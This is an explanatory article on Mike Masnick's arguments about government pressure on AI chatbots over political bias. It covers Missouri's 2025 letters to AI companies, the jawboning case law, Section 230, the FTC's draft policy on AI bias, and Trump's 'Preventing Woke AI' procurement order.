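# Mike Masnick on the "woke AI" order and government pressure over chatbot political bias

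## Who Mike Masnick is and what counts as jawboning

Mike Masnick is an American writer on technology policy and the founder of Techdirt, a blog on technology, law and civil liberties that has run since 1998. He argues that US officials may not use their powers to change what AI chatbots such as ChatGPT say about politics. Two government actions in July 2025 raised the issue. On July 9 the Missouri Attorney General's Office (2025), then under Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how their chatbots ranked President Donald Trump. On July 23 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. In a New York Times column that week, *The chat-bot culture wars are here*, Kevin Roose treated the two actions as one campaign and said critics call the method jawboning.

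Masnick was writing about this kind of pressure long before chatbots. He lists among his best-known ideas an "Impossibility Theorem", that nobody can moderate content well at large scale, and a 2019 paper, *Protocols, Not Platforms*, which helped inspire the social network Bluesky. He also lists a seat on Bluesky's board. The board seat gives him a stake, since a company that moderates other people's posts benefits when the law doesn't restrict how it does so. Columbia World Projects' *Mike Masnick* credits him with coining "the Streisand effect", in which trying to suppress something online draws more attention to it. He founded a think tank, the Copia Institute, which owns Techdirt and, according to WPR's *Cathy Gellis*, submits briefs in court cases to which it isn't a party. Techdirt also publishes other writers, so its articles don't necessarily reflect his opinion.

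Much of what Masnick has said about Missouri comes from Ctrl-Alt-Speech, the weekly podcast he makes with Ben Whitelaw, editor of the newsletter Everything in Moderation. They discussed the Missouri letters in the July 10, 2025 episode, *Move Fast and Mistake Things*, one day after Bailey's office sent them.

### Persuasion and coercion

Jawboning is informal pressure by officials on a private company to change the speech it carries or produces. An official writes a letter or calls a meeting, without issuing an order or bringing a case, and hopes the company will do what she could not lawfully make it do. Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) uses the word for attempts to bully people into a result the government could not directly mandate. Much jawboning is legal, because the First Amendment allows officials to hold views, argue for them and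 criticize people who disagree, as long as they don't coerce anyone.

The line goes back to the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which could investigate and recommend prosecutions but could not punish anyone. The commission voted on which books and magazines were "objectionable" for readers under 18, *Peyton Place* among them, and sent at least 35 notices to the wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons. It usually asked politely for the company's cooperation or thanked it in advance. In one notice, it added that cooperation would "eliminate the necessity of our recommending prosecution". A police officer usually visited soon after a notice arrived to ask what the company had done. The company stopped filling orders for the listed titles, collected unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers.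 Rhode Island's attorney general conceded that several of the titles were not legally obscene.

The state argued that the commission only gave advice and that Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring it. The justices agreed that he could legally have ignored it but considered that irrelevant. "People do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats", they wrote, and they found that Silverstein had not complied voluntarily. So an agency with no power to punish can still coerce if it can plausibly bring in someone who has that power.

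Sixty-one years later, in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously applied the same rule to a much more powerful official, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York. The NRA, a gun-rights group, sued her. It alleged that she met executives of the insurer Lloyd's in February 2018, raised technical violations unrelated to the NRA, and said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Two months later she sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had considered her actions permissible government speech and ordinary law enforcement. The Supreme Court disagreed because the appeals court had looked at each allegation in isolation. The case was at an early stage, so the justices assumed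 that the NRA's account was true and decided that it described a violation. They left open whether the events had happened that way.

The Second Circuit had used four factors to tell coercion from persuasion, and the justices accepted them as useful guideposts:

- Word choice and tone. Politeness does not settle much: the justices in *Bantam Books* described Silverstein's courteous notices as "phrased virtually as orders".
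- Regulatory authority. Vullo could open investigations, bring civil charges and negotiate fines. The more direct an official's power over a company, the less free the company will feel to ignore her.
- Whether the recipient perceived a threat. Silverstein pulled the books. Lloyd's agreed to stop underwriting firearm-related policies, and the minutes of a later board meeting recorded that the investigation had turned guns into a regulatory, legal and compliance matter.
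- Whether the message referred to adverse consequences. The reference can be implicit, and an offer of leniency counts as much as a threat of prosecution.

No factor is decisive. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts often have to examine all the circumstances and that the line is not always clear.

Take a state attorney general who dislikes a chatbot's answer about the governor's budget. Here are two letters she might send, both invented:

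> Your chatbot tells people that the governor's budget cuts school funding. This is false and a disgrace, and I will keep saying so in public until you fix it. I have attached the figures.

> We noticed that your chatbot describes the governor's budget as a cut to school funding. My office enforces the consumer-protection law, and we are choosing which AI companies to examine this year. We would be glad to hear that the answer has changed.

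The rude letter is persuasion because the attorney general promises only more criticism. The justices in *Vullo* cited an appeals court that very much doubted whether official criticism without any threatened sanction violates anyone's rights. The courteous letter is coercion because she links her choice of whom to investigate to what the chatbot says about the governor. Judging by tone alone would get both letters wrong. But she has the same authority in both cases, and a nervous company might well take even the rude letter as a warning.

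*Vullo* also addresses a defense that any attorney general is likely to raise, that the office is only enforcing a valid law. The insurance programs in that case were illegal under New York law, and Vullo was free to pursue those violations. The Supreme Court held that their illegality did not excuse using enforcement to punish the NRA's advocacy. Bailey almost certainly knew about the decision, because his name appears on a brief from state attorneys general that urged the justices to side with the NRA.

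### Murthy v. Missouri

In the best-known jawboning case of recent years, Missouri was the side complaining about government pressure. Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials and agencies in May 2022, and five social-media users later joined the suit. Bailey took over the case from his predecessor, Eric Schmitt, who had started it. Kazaryan and Haek, of the free-expression group The Future of Free Speech, quote the complaint's central charge that Biden administration officials "coerced, threatened, and pressured social-media platforms" into censoring disfavored views.

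The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) had real evidence of government pressure, according to the Supreme Court's opinion. White House staff pressed Facebook through much of 2021 to suppress posts against COVID-19 vaccines. One official, unhappy with the company's answers, wrote, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." White House spokespeople publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, a statute that protects online services from many lawsuits. Other agencies flagged posts about the virus or elections.

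On July 4, 2023, Terry Doughty, a federal district judge in Louisiana, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. It barred the White House, several agencies and scores of officials from "urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing in any manner" the removal of protected speech. Urging is persuasion, so the order went well beyond banning coercion. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above Doughty, narrowed the order to a ban on coercing or "significantly encouraging" the platforms, but agreed that White House officials and the FBI had likely done both.

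The Supreme Court reversed in June 2024, ruling six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing. To have standing, a person must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would remedy. Because these plaintiffs wanted to stop future pressure, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one plaintiff's speech in response to a particular official's actions. The majority found that they had not shown this. The platforms had started moderating the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before the officials' messages began, and the most intense contacts had largely subsided by 2022. Even the plaintiff with the best evidence, the health activist Jill Hines, could not show that she was likely to suffer government-induced moderation again. The majority expressly declined to decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

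Masnick made a stronger claim to Whitelaw, saying that the Court had looked at the record and found no abuse of the First Amendment, and that there were also "some procedural aspects." In fact, the Court's holding was entirely procedural, and the majority acknowledged that officials had played a role in at least some of the platforms' decisions. Masnick also said Doughty's order stopped basically any official from ever talking to any tech company. The order's wording was narrower than that, but his underlying objection is sound, because the order did forbid plain persuasion.

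The Supreme Court's opinion supports Masnick's low view of the evidence. In a long footnote, the Court said that many of Doughty's factual findings "appear to be clearly erroneous". For example, Doughty wrote that Twitter had a streamlined process for "censorship requests" from the White House, but the document he cited concerned an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter. Masnick was also more cautious in 2023. Pixel Envy's *Missouri v. Biden Ruling Limited by U.S. Court* quotes him calling the Fifth Circuit's decision a "mostly appropriate slap on the wrist" that might keep the administration from "straying too close to the 1st Amendment line again". The word "again" suggests he thought the administration had strayed too close before, which is hard to reconcile with a record in which nothing was wrong.

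The Trump administration settled with the remaining plaintiffs in March 2026, but people still disagree about who won the case. Schmitt, by then a senator, announced a victory. Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden 'Settlement' Is A Fake Victory* called the case a clear loss. It granted that the ruling was technically about standing, but argued that the reasons for denying standing had demolished the censorship theory. This is a better argument than the one on the podcast, but it goes too far in claiming that the justices found no coercion was happening. They found that these plaintiffs had not connected their own injuries to it. The Missouri Attorney General's Office errs in the other direction when it lists Doughty's findings, such as at least 22 instances of "unrelenting pressure" from the White House, as though they had survived the appeal intact. DiResta (2026) gives the most accurate account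 in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*. The settlement contains no admission, covers only the plaintiffs' own speech on five platforms, and lets the agencies keep telling platforms that a post is false, provided they don't threaten punishment. No final judgment settled whether unconstitutional jawboning took place.

Masnick's criticism of Missouri would be only slightly weaker if his summary of *Murthy* were wrong, because the rule he needs comes from *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*. But his reading of *Murthy* limits that criticism. If officials may complain to companies as much as they like without threatening them, so may Bailey, and Masnick has to base his objection to the Missouri letters on a threat in them.

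*Murthy* also matters for chatbots because it limits who can sue. In *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, the businesses under pressure gave in, and the lawsuits came from the publishers and the NRA respectively. When an AI company is pressured over its own chatbot's answers, there is no outside publisher to sue. If the company quietly changes the answers, its users are left with the grievance, and the majority in *Murthy* called a general right to sue over what one can no longer read "startlingly broad". The company may well prefer to give in. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, made that point about the Missouri letters in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, saying that the formal rule matters little when the political incentive is to appease.

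### Section 230

Biden's White House talked about changing Section 230 while it was pressing the platforms, and Bailey's office later suggested that AI companies might lose the law's protection for not being neutral. Section 230 shields online services from liability for content that other people supply, whether or not the services are neutral. If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but generally not Facebook. If Facebook writes the libel itself, Section 230 does not protect it. Masnick told Whitelaw that the phrase "neutral platform" does not appear in the law, and that Chris Cox, the Republican who co-wrote it, had told him in an interview that its purpose was to encourage platforms to moderate. A neutrality condition would defeat that purpose, because a site would risk losing its protection whenever it decided to exclude some kind of content. Masnick also points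 out that a company cannot forfeit the protection by behaving badly, because the law covers some content and not other content, rather than giving the company a status it could lose. Chatbots may turn out to fall partly outside the law because the company's own system composes the answers, but that would depend on who produced the words, not on whether the chatbot was biased.

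## The Missouri letters and the claim that a chatbot's ranking was consumer fraud

The Missouri letters grew out of a single question that researchers at MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the conservative Media Research Center, put to six chatbots on June 23, 2025. They asked each one to "rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically in regards to antisemitism." Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek put him first. Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer. The researchers published the results three days later as evidence of political bias and reported no repeat runs.

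The chatbots' reasons varied. Gemini pointed to statements that seemed to play down white-supremacist antisemitism, such as Trump's "very fine people on both sides" remark after the 2017 Charlottesville rally. The researchers call this reading of the remark a hoax, because Trump went on to say he did not mean the neo-Nazis. Meta AI marked Trump down for overreach, citing his threat to revoke Harvard's tax exemption over allegations of antisemitism. Grok and DeepSeek credited him with moving the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and with the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states. Some answers were poor. Meta AI, for example, put Joe Biden first even though it reported that its search had found no direct information on his stance.

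Bailey's letters went out on July 9. In the one to Microsoft, the Missouri Attorney General's Office (2025) cited the test, called the result a failure to "arrive at the truth", and expressed concern that the company's representations to Missouri consumers were inaccurate. It then asked for "voluntary compliance" with four requests:

- Say whether the company has ever had a policy or practice of designing its algorithms to disfavor people for their politics, including by choosing inputs for reasons other than accuracy.
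- Say whether it has reason to believe that its algorithms do this in practice.
- Provide all documents about using the AI system to ban, down-rank, suppress or otherwise obscure any input "in order to produce a deliberately curated response".
- Provide all documents and communications about why the chatbot ranked Trump unfavorably on antisemitism, or put certain narratives about the nation's founding ahead of "objective historical facts".

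The company was to contact the office if it needed more than 30 days. Adi Robertson of The Verge, quoted in Platformer, said the request about obscured inputs could cover nearly every document on how a company trains its model.

The letter to Microsoft also misreports the test. Bailey's office wrote that Copilot was one of three chatbots that rated Trump "dead last" and that another chatbot had refused to answer, but Copilot was the one that refused. The office therefore asked Microsoft for every record that would explain a ranking Copilot never produced. It evidently had the right facts, because its press release of the same day, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, correctly names ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as the three.

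Masnick noticed the mix-up and told Whitelaw that Bailey seemed to be treating even a refusal to answer as consumer fraud. The press release supports his reading, since it lists Copilot among the platforms that gave "deeply misleading answers". The headline of his Techdirt article, *Missouri AG: Any AI That Doesn't Praise Donald Trump Might Be "Consumer Fraud" (No, Really)*, is therefore less exaggerated than it looks.

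### The theory of fraud

Bailey never set out his legal theory in full. When Whitelaw asked what it was, Masnick answered that he was assuming "way too much" in supposing that there was one. Pieced together from the letters and the press release, it seems to go like this:

1. The companies tell customers that their chatbots are neutral and report facts.
2. A neutral chatbot could not put Trump last on antisemitism, because his record is a matter of objective fact.
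3. So the companies are deceiving Missourians, which the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, the state's law against deception and false advertising, forbids.
4. Because the companies are not neutral, they may also lose their immunity under Section 230.

A false-advertising case needs a claim by the advertiser, and Bailey's office did not identify one. The letter to Microsoft quotes no advertisement, terms of service or remark by an executive. Instead, it says sarcastically that "we're supposed to believe" chatbots simply find facts and present them without bias. Masnick said that the letter "doesn't even suggest a theory of fraud". This is slightly unfair, because the office named a statute and suggested that the company's representations were false. But Microsoft could not have told from the letter which representation Bailey meant.

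The claim that a neutral chatbot could not put Trump last is even weaker. Masnick objected that Bailey had listed a few pro-Israel acts and concluded that Trump can't be antisemitic. He also believed that Bailey had copied the list from the Media Research Center. The letter does list the embassy, the Accords and Trump's Jewish relatives in the same order as the center did, but it adds a line about military and economic support for Israel.

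The deeper problem is that the question doesn't say what to rank the presidents by. The criterion could be policy toward Israel, remarks about white supremacists, the treatment of universities, or the number of antisemitic incidents during each presidency, which the researchers themselves used against Biden. Trump could reasonably come first for someone who cares most about the embassy and the Accords, or last for someone who cares most about Charlottesville. Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, also says that the answer will differ with one's values. Even Dan Schneider, a vice president at MRC Free Speech America, mocked Gemini because it "pretends to have an opinion on antisemitism". If the ranking is an opinion, a court has no way to find it false.

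Bailey would have had a stronger case if he had cited a checkable error, such as a misquotation or a wrong date. In his press release, he accuses Gemini of "barely concealed radical rhetoric" about America's founders, principles and even dates, but as Brown notes, he gives no examples.

Masnick also thought the test proved little. Chatbots compose a new answer each time, and he bet that anyone who kept asking would get different rankings. He hadn't checked this properly. In the only trial he reported, one chatbot, which he thought was ChatGPT, matched the researchers' result by ranking Trump as the most antisemitic, with a long list of reasons and links. He is right that six single answers cannot show how often each chatbot puts Trump last, let alone that somebody designed it to. But variation wouldn't clear the companies either, because a chatbot that put Trump last 90 times out of 100 would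 still have a strong lean. To measure any lean, someone would have to ask many times, reword the question and try it with other politicians and topics.

Masnick answers that Section 230 has no neutrality requirement, so a company can't forfeit its immunity by being biased. He told Whitelaw that Bailey had put "neutral platform" in quotation marks as if quoting the statute. The letter to Microsoft actually says "neutral publishers" and puts the quotation marks around "safe harbor", but it makes the same mistake about the law. The press release has a better version of the argument, which contrasts platforms that host other people's content with companies that create their own. Brown accepts that distinction but says it doesn't help Bailey, because losing the immunity matters only if the content breaks some law, and expressing a low opinion of Trump is legal.

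### Whether the letter was a threat

Bailey still has a respectable defense. His office asked two questions, requested two sets of documents and described compliance as voluntary. It never asked for a different ranking. States may punish false advertising, which the First Amendment does not protect. If a company advertised, "We never instruct our chatbot to favor any politician," while secretly instructing it to rank one party's presidents lower, an attorney general could sue over that advertisement without having any view about presidents. She could hardly discover the instructions without asking, and Bailey requested this kind of information when he asked about company policy.

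He also had a stronger tool that he did not use here, the civil investigative demand, which compels a company to hand over documents much as a subpoena does. The Missouri Attorney General's Office announced one to Google and Meta in another investigation.

Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, accepted in an interview with Platformer that Bailey may enforce consumer-protection law, but she objected that he may not use the threat of an investigation to pressure companies into changing how their products rank Trump. Evelyn Douek called the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous". Lakier's argument holds only if Bailey made a threat, though, and the four factors that the Supreme Court endorsed in *Vullo* are a reasonable way to judge whether he did.

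The polite request for "voluntary compliance" means little, and Bailey undercut it the same day with a press release that calls the document a "formal demand letter" and quotes him as saying, "We will not allow AI to become just another tool for manipulation."

Bailey's authority strongly supports the case for coercion, because he could investigate the companies and sue them. Masnick pointed out that the request could escalate into a civil investigative demand, which a company would have to go to court to resist. The Rhode Island commission in *Bantam Books* had no such powers. Bailey had much less power over Section 230, because judges decide whom it protects.

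There is little evidence of how the companies perceived the letters. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond when Platformer asked. Their silence could reflect fear, indifference or a lawyer's routine advice to say nothing. *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, from the free-speech group FIRE, asserts that the threat "no doubt put considerable pressure" on OpenAI to revise its answers, but gives no evidence that OpenAI revised any.

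On adverse consequences, Bailey's office told Microsoft that its activities "fall squarely within my authority" under the consumer-protection law and then raised the possible loss of immunity. The office did not explain how to avoid these consequences, and its letters offered no deal like the one the NRA said Vullo had offered Lloyd's.

Bailey's choice of recipients does much to fill that gap. He wrote to the three companies whose chatbots put Trump last and to the one whose chatbot refused, but not to xAI or DeepSeek, whose chatbots put Trump first. If he wanted to know whether AI companies secretly slant their products, he had as much reason to ask xAI. In the same week, as Masnick and Whitelaw discussed, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" and producing antisemitic posts after xAI edited its instructions to make it less "woke". Bailey's selection looks like viewpoint discrimination,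 meaning that the government treats speech differently depending on the opinion expressed. It also lets a company infer which answer would have spared it a letter. A court could well find coercion on these facts, but the lack of any explicit demand or visible reaction makes the case less one-sided than Masnick suggests.

### Investigation as punishment

The companies could also argue that Bailey was investigating them in retaliation for speech, which can violate the First Amendment whether or not he wanted a different answer. A court had already ruled against Bailey on this issue. In 2023 Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, reported that X was showing ads next to neo-Nazi posts. Bailey and the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, responded by investigating the group under their states' consumer-protection laws. Amit Mehta, a federal district judge in Washington, blocked both demands for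 documents in 2024, finding that they were probably retaliation for the group's journalism. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the injunction against Paxton in May 2025, less than six weeks before the Missouri letters.

These rulings weaken the defense that Bailey only asked questions, since an attorney general's questions can themselves be the punishment. Brown thinks Bailey sent the letters to make work for companies whose chatbots give answers he dislikes, and perhaps to find material that would embarrass them. Douek likewise expected that internal emails in which employees criticize conservatives would be useful to Bailey whether or not he sued. But Media Matters had faced compulsory demands, whereas the AI companies could legally ignore Bailey's request. Media Matters had also shown that its reporters were holding back stories, and a judge would want comparable evidence from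 the AI companies.

If Missouri had gone on to compel the documents, a later Supreme Court decision would have helped the companies get into federal court. *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, decided unanimously on April 29, 2026, arose from New Jersey's subpoena for donor information from a religious nonprofit that runs anti-abortion pregnancy centers. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) reports the holding that the group had standing to sue because the subpoena had already injured its freedom of association. Sidley's *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* suggests the ruling could make federal court more accessible to anyone who receives such a demand from a state attorney general.

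Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* goes further and reports that the justices found a likely First Amendment violation. But they did not end the investigation. In June the group went back to a trial judge to ask for an order blocking the subpoena, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026). The decision may also be narrower than AI companies would like. People may stop giving to a cause if the state can learn their names, but it is less obvious that a request for training records discourages anyone from speaking.

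New Jersey's investigation also shows that one of Masnick's warnings was realistic. He told Whitelaw that if Bailey got away with this, a Democratic attorney general could go after AI companies for providing anti-abortion information or pro-gun material. New Jersey's Democratic attorney general had already used the same legal tool, consumer-protection law, in 2023 to investigate an anti-abortion group, though not a chatbot. This may be Masnick's most persuasive argument, because readers can accept it even if they think the chatbots were wrong about Trump.

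### The charge of inconsistency

Nearly everyone who criticized the letters cited *Murthy*, Missouri's own jawboning case. Kazaryan and Haek argue that Bailey was attempting what his own complaint had condemned. Bailey, the only party in the dispute with government power, saw no conflict. In the letters, his office gave the lawsuit as the reason for its concern. Its theory was that chatbots had become "Factcheck 2.0", a new way to suppress the opinions that the Biden White House had wanted gone. Brown replies that a chatbot's low ranking of Trump does not suppress anything Trump says.

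Masnick went further and called the letters "way worse" than anything Missouri had accused the Biden administration of. That is hard to defend, because Missouri had alleged a long campaign of threats that led platforms to take down ordinary people's posts, whereas Bailey sent four letters. A narrower comparison favors Masnick, since Bailey could open a case himself against the companies he wrote to, while the White House would have needed Congress to change Section 230. Inconsistency doesn't make the letters unlawful, but with or without a threat, they would have had trouble under the order Missouri had won from Doughty, which banned even urging.

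### What followed

After Bailey left office, FIRE wrote that he had not sued the companies. Masnick had guessed on the podcast that Bailey might be seeking a job in the Trump administration, and the next month the administration named him co-deputy director of the FBI. Catherine Hanaway succeeded him in September 2025. The press release about the chatbots is now on her office's website under "OLD Bailey Press Releases".

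States have since brought more conventional deception cases against AI companies. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, the core allegation is that OpenAI publicly marketed ChatGPT as safe when it was not. Whether or not they succeed, these suits, unlike Bailey's letters, are based on a claim the company made about its product, and a judge can decide them without assessing how presidents should be ranked.

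The closest successor to Bailey's theory is a policy statement that the FTC (2026), the federal consumer-protection agency, proposed on July 1, 2026. It addresses AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. In a December 2025 executive order aimed mainly at state AI laws, Trump had told the agency to prepare such a statement. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comments, due by July 31.

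Bailey never identified a promise to consumers, but the FTC's draft finds an implicit one in how companies market AI. The draft argues that companies present AI as a tool for solving problems, so customers reasonably expect it to aim for true and accurate answers. Reed Smith quotes the commission's conclusion that companies that steer their systems toward "unexpected objectives" are likely to deceive customers unless they add adequate disclaimers. TechFreedom (2026) quotes another passage, about undisclosed biases that contradict "explicit and implicit claims of accuracy and neutrality".

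Moriarty (2026), a lawyer who advised the FTC's previous chair, points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the legal analysis covers what companies claim about their chatbots, not the chatbots' output. A company could build a left-wing chatbot if it told its customers so. By the same reasoning, a low ranking for Trump would not be deceptive in itself. The FTC would need to show that the company had deliberately slanted the chatbot and had not told customers, and one answer cannot show either.

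Moriarty doubts that the implied promise is enough to support a deception claim. In an older case, *International Harvester*, the commission itself refused to treat a pure omission as deception, because deception would then have almost no limits. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, a guest article on Techdirt, Fentonmiller (2026) objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argues that the proposal discriminates by viewpoint and that the disclaimers would be compelled speech.

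Masnick had criticized the FTC in similar terms a week earlier. In a June 23 Techdirt post, he accused the agency of suing a transgender-health nonprofit to punish its speech, a month after a federal court had found that the agency's investigation of the group violated the First Amendment. Moriarty recalls that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, himself raised a First Amendment objection when the commission referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department. In his dissent, Ferguson wrote that applying the FTC Act in that case was "in direct conflict with the guarantees of the First Amendment".

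## The "woke AI" order and pressure through government purchasing

In his order of July 23, 2025, Trump only instructed federal agencies about which language models to buy, so unlike Bailey, he did not need a theory of fraud. A buyer may turn down a product for almost any reason, which makes the order harder to object to than the Missouri letters. A critic has to show that the government is using its purchases to change what chatbots tell everyone else.

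### What the order requires

The order applies to executive and military departments, independent agencies and government-owned corporations when they buy a large language model. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), they may buy only models "developed in accordance with" two Unbiased AI Principles:

- Truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
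- Ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

DEI is the only dogma that Trump named, and he defined it broadly. His definition includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often people of each race or sex appear in a model's output, and discriminating by race or sex. It also includes incorporating "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Suppressing facts is a defect in any chatbot, but the listed concepts are contested ideas, and Trump did not explain how a model trained on a great deal of sociology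 could avoid incorporating them.

He gave three examples of the problem without naming the products. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of people of other races. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

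Every new federal contract for a language model must require compliance with the principles. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the system.

Trump also gave vendors considerable latitude. He told the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending and purchasing, to account for technical limitations and avoid being too prescriptive. Vendors may meet the duty to be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Agencies should avoid, where possible, making them disclose the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A company could perhaps keep a slant that it discloses, but this is uncertain because the order separately requires the model to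 be neutral.

### How agencies judge compliance

The budget office's director, Russell Vought, had 120 days to issue instructions but took three weeks longer. In his memorandum of December 11, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, he repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI" and didn't mention DEI anywhere else.

Vought set no test or pass mark. Agencies judge a model mainly from documents the vendor supplies. They must request the acceptable-use policy, user guides, and the summary "cards" in which developers describe a model's training, risks and test scores. The vendor must also give users a way to report answers that violate the principles.

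An agency may request more, for example if the public will use the chatbot. It can ask for the system prompt, the kinds of answers the vendor's filters block, and any results from political bias tests. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the U.S. federal government.

These terms go into all new contracts. Agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend one. Vought exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. He told agencies to write requirements that let them end a contract if a vendor refused to correct a violation. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

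Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticizes the arrangement as too weak because vendors evaluate themselves and existing contracts get little scrutiny. A lenient procedure without a fixed standard also gives officials plenty of discretion, even if someone worried about free speech might welcome the leniency. Little in the memorandum would stop an official from punishing a vendor for one embarrassing answer.

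The General Services Administration, which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, has also been drafting a standard AI clause. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), drew objections. The agency replaced it on June 17, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version caps what a vendor can owe for decommissioning and requires written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government ends a contract for cause. The new version also drops a broad license to use a vendor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause was still a proposal on August 3, the date of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's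 *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

### Masnick's objection

Masnick's 2026 posts on Trump's AI policy give the order very little space, and two of the Techdirt articles that attack it are by other people. Tori Noble and Kit Walsh of EFF wrote *President Trump's War On "Woke AI" Is A Civil Liberties Nightmare*, which EFF published before Techdirt did. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote *Trump's Two-Faced AI Policy*.

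The closest thing to a verdict from Masnick is an aside in the May 5, 2026 Techdirt post *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*. Masnick probably wrote the post, since he linked to it the next month in a signed post that makes the same argument. The author complains that much of Trump's AI plan looked like a culture-war effort to keep "woke" chatbots from being made, and adds that this "sure sounds like a suppression of speech". He doesn't call it jawboning, though the critics Roose cited did.

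Masnick made this point only in an aside, but what he said about Missouri suggests how he would argue it. The argument would probably go like this. Officials may not coerce a private company into changing lawful speech, and a chatbot's answers about politics are lawful speech, even if they annoy the president. The order is meant to stop companies from making chatbots that express certain views, so it suppresses speech even though it works by keeping those chatbots out of federal contracts.

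The claim that the order has that purpose is the weakest part of this argument, and the evidence for it is mixed. Trump began the order with how "Americans of all ages" learn and get information, which has little to do with office software for civil servants, and none of his three examples involves a federal agency. When he announced it, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), he encouraged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, but encouragement on its own is persuasion, which the First Amendment allows. Stronger evidence comes from officials who had worked on the order. They told Roose, in his paraphrase, that pressure through federal purchasing was necessary to stop AI developers from putting their thumbs on the scale.

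However, Trump wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". He did not order any company to change a product it sells to the public.

Noble and Walsh explain how the order could still affect the public. They accept that the government may buy only services that reflect its own views. But lucrative contracts can push companies to add features, or biases, they would not otherwise have chosen, and these "often roll down to the user". This is plausible, because a company saves money by selling everyone the same model, but they don't name a company that had changed its public chatbot to win a contract. In an AP report that WCCB Charlotte published as *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, the civil-rights advocate Alejandra Montoya-Boyer predicted "massive influence in the industry" because tech companies were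 already giving in to the administration on other matters.

### Unconstitutional conditions

The government has no duty to buy anyone's chatbot, but it may not require a company to give up a constitutional right in return for a contract. Lawyers call this an unconstitutional condition. The most useful case for assessing the order is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013).

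Congress had offered money to organizations that fought HIV and AIDS abroad, on two conditions. They could not spend it on promoting prostitution or its legalization, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The organizations that sued accepted the spending restriction but not the required policy. Some of their work depended on the trust of prostitutes, and they feared having to censor what they said at conferences and in publications they had paid for themselves.

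The Supreme Court struck down the pledge by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the funded program. He conceded that the line is hardly clear. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought that the government could choose partners who shared its aims, and that a group that disliked the pledge could turn down the money. Defenders of the order need essentially the same argument, which the majority rejected.

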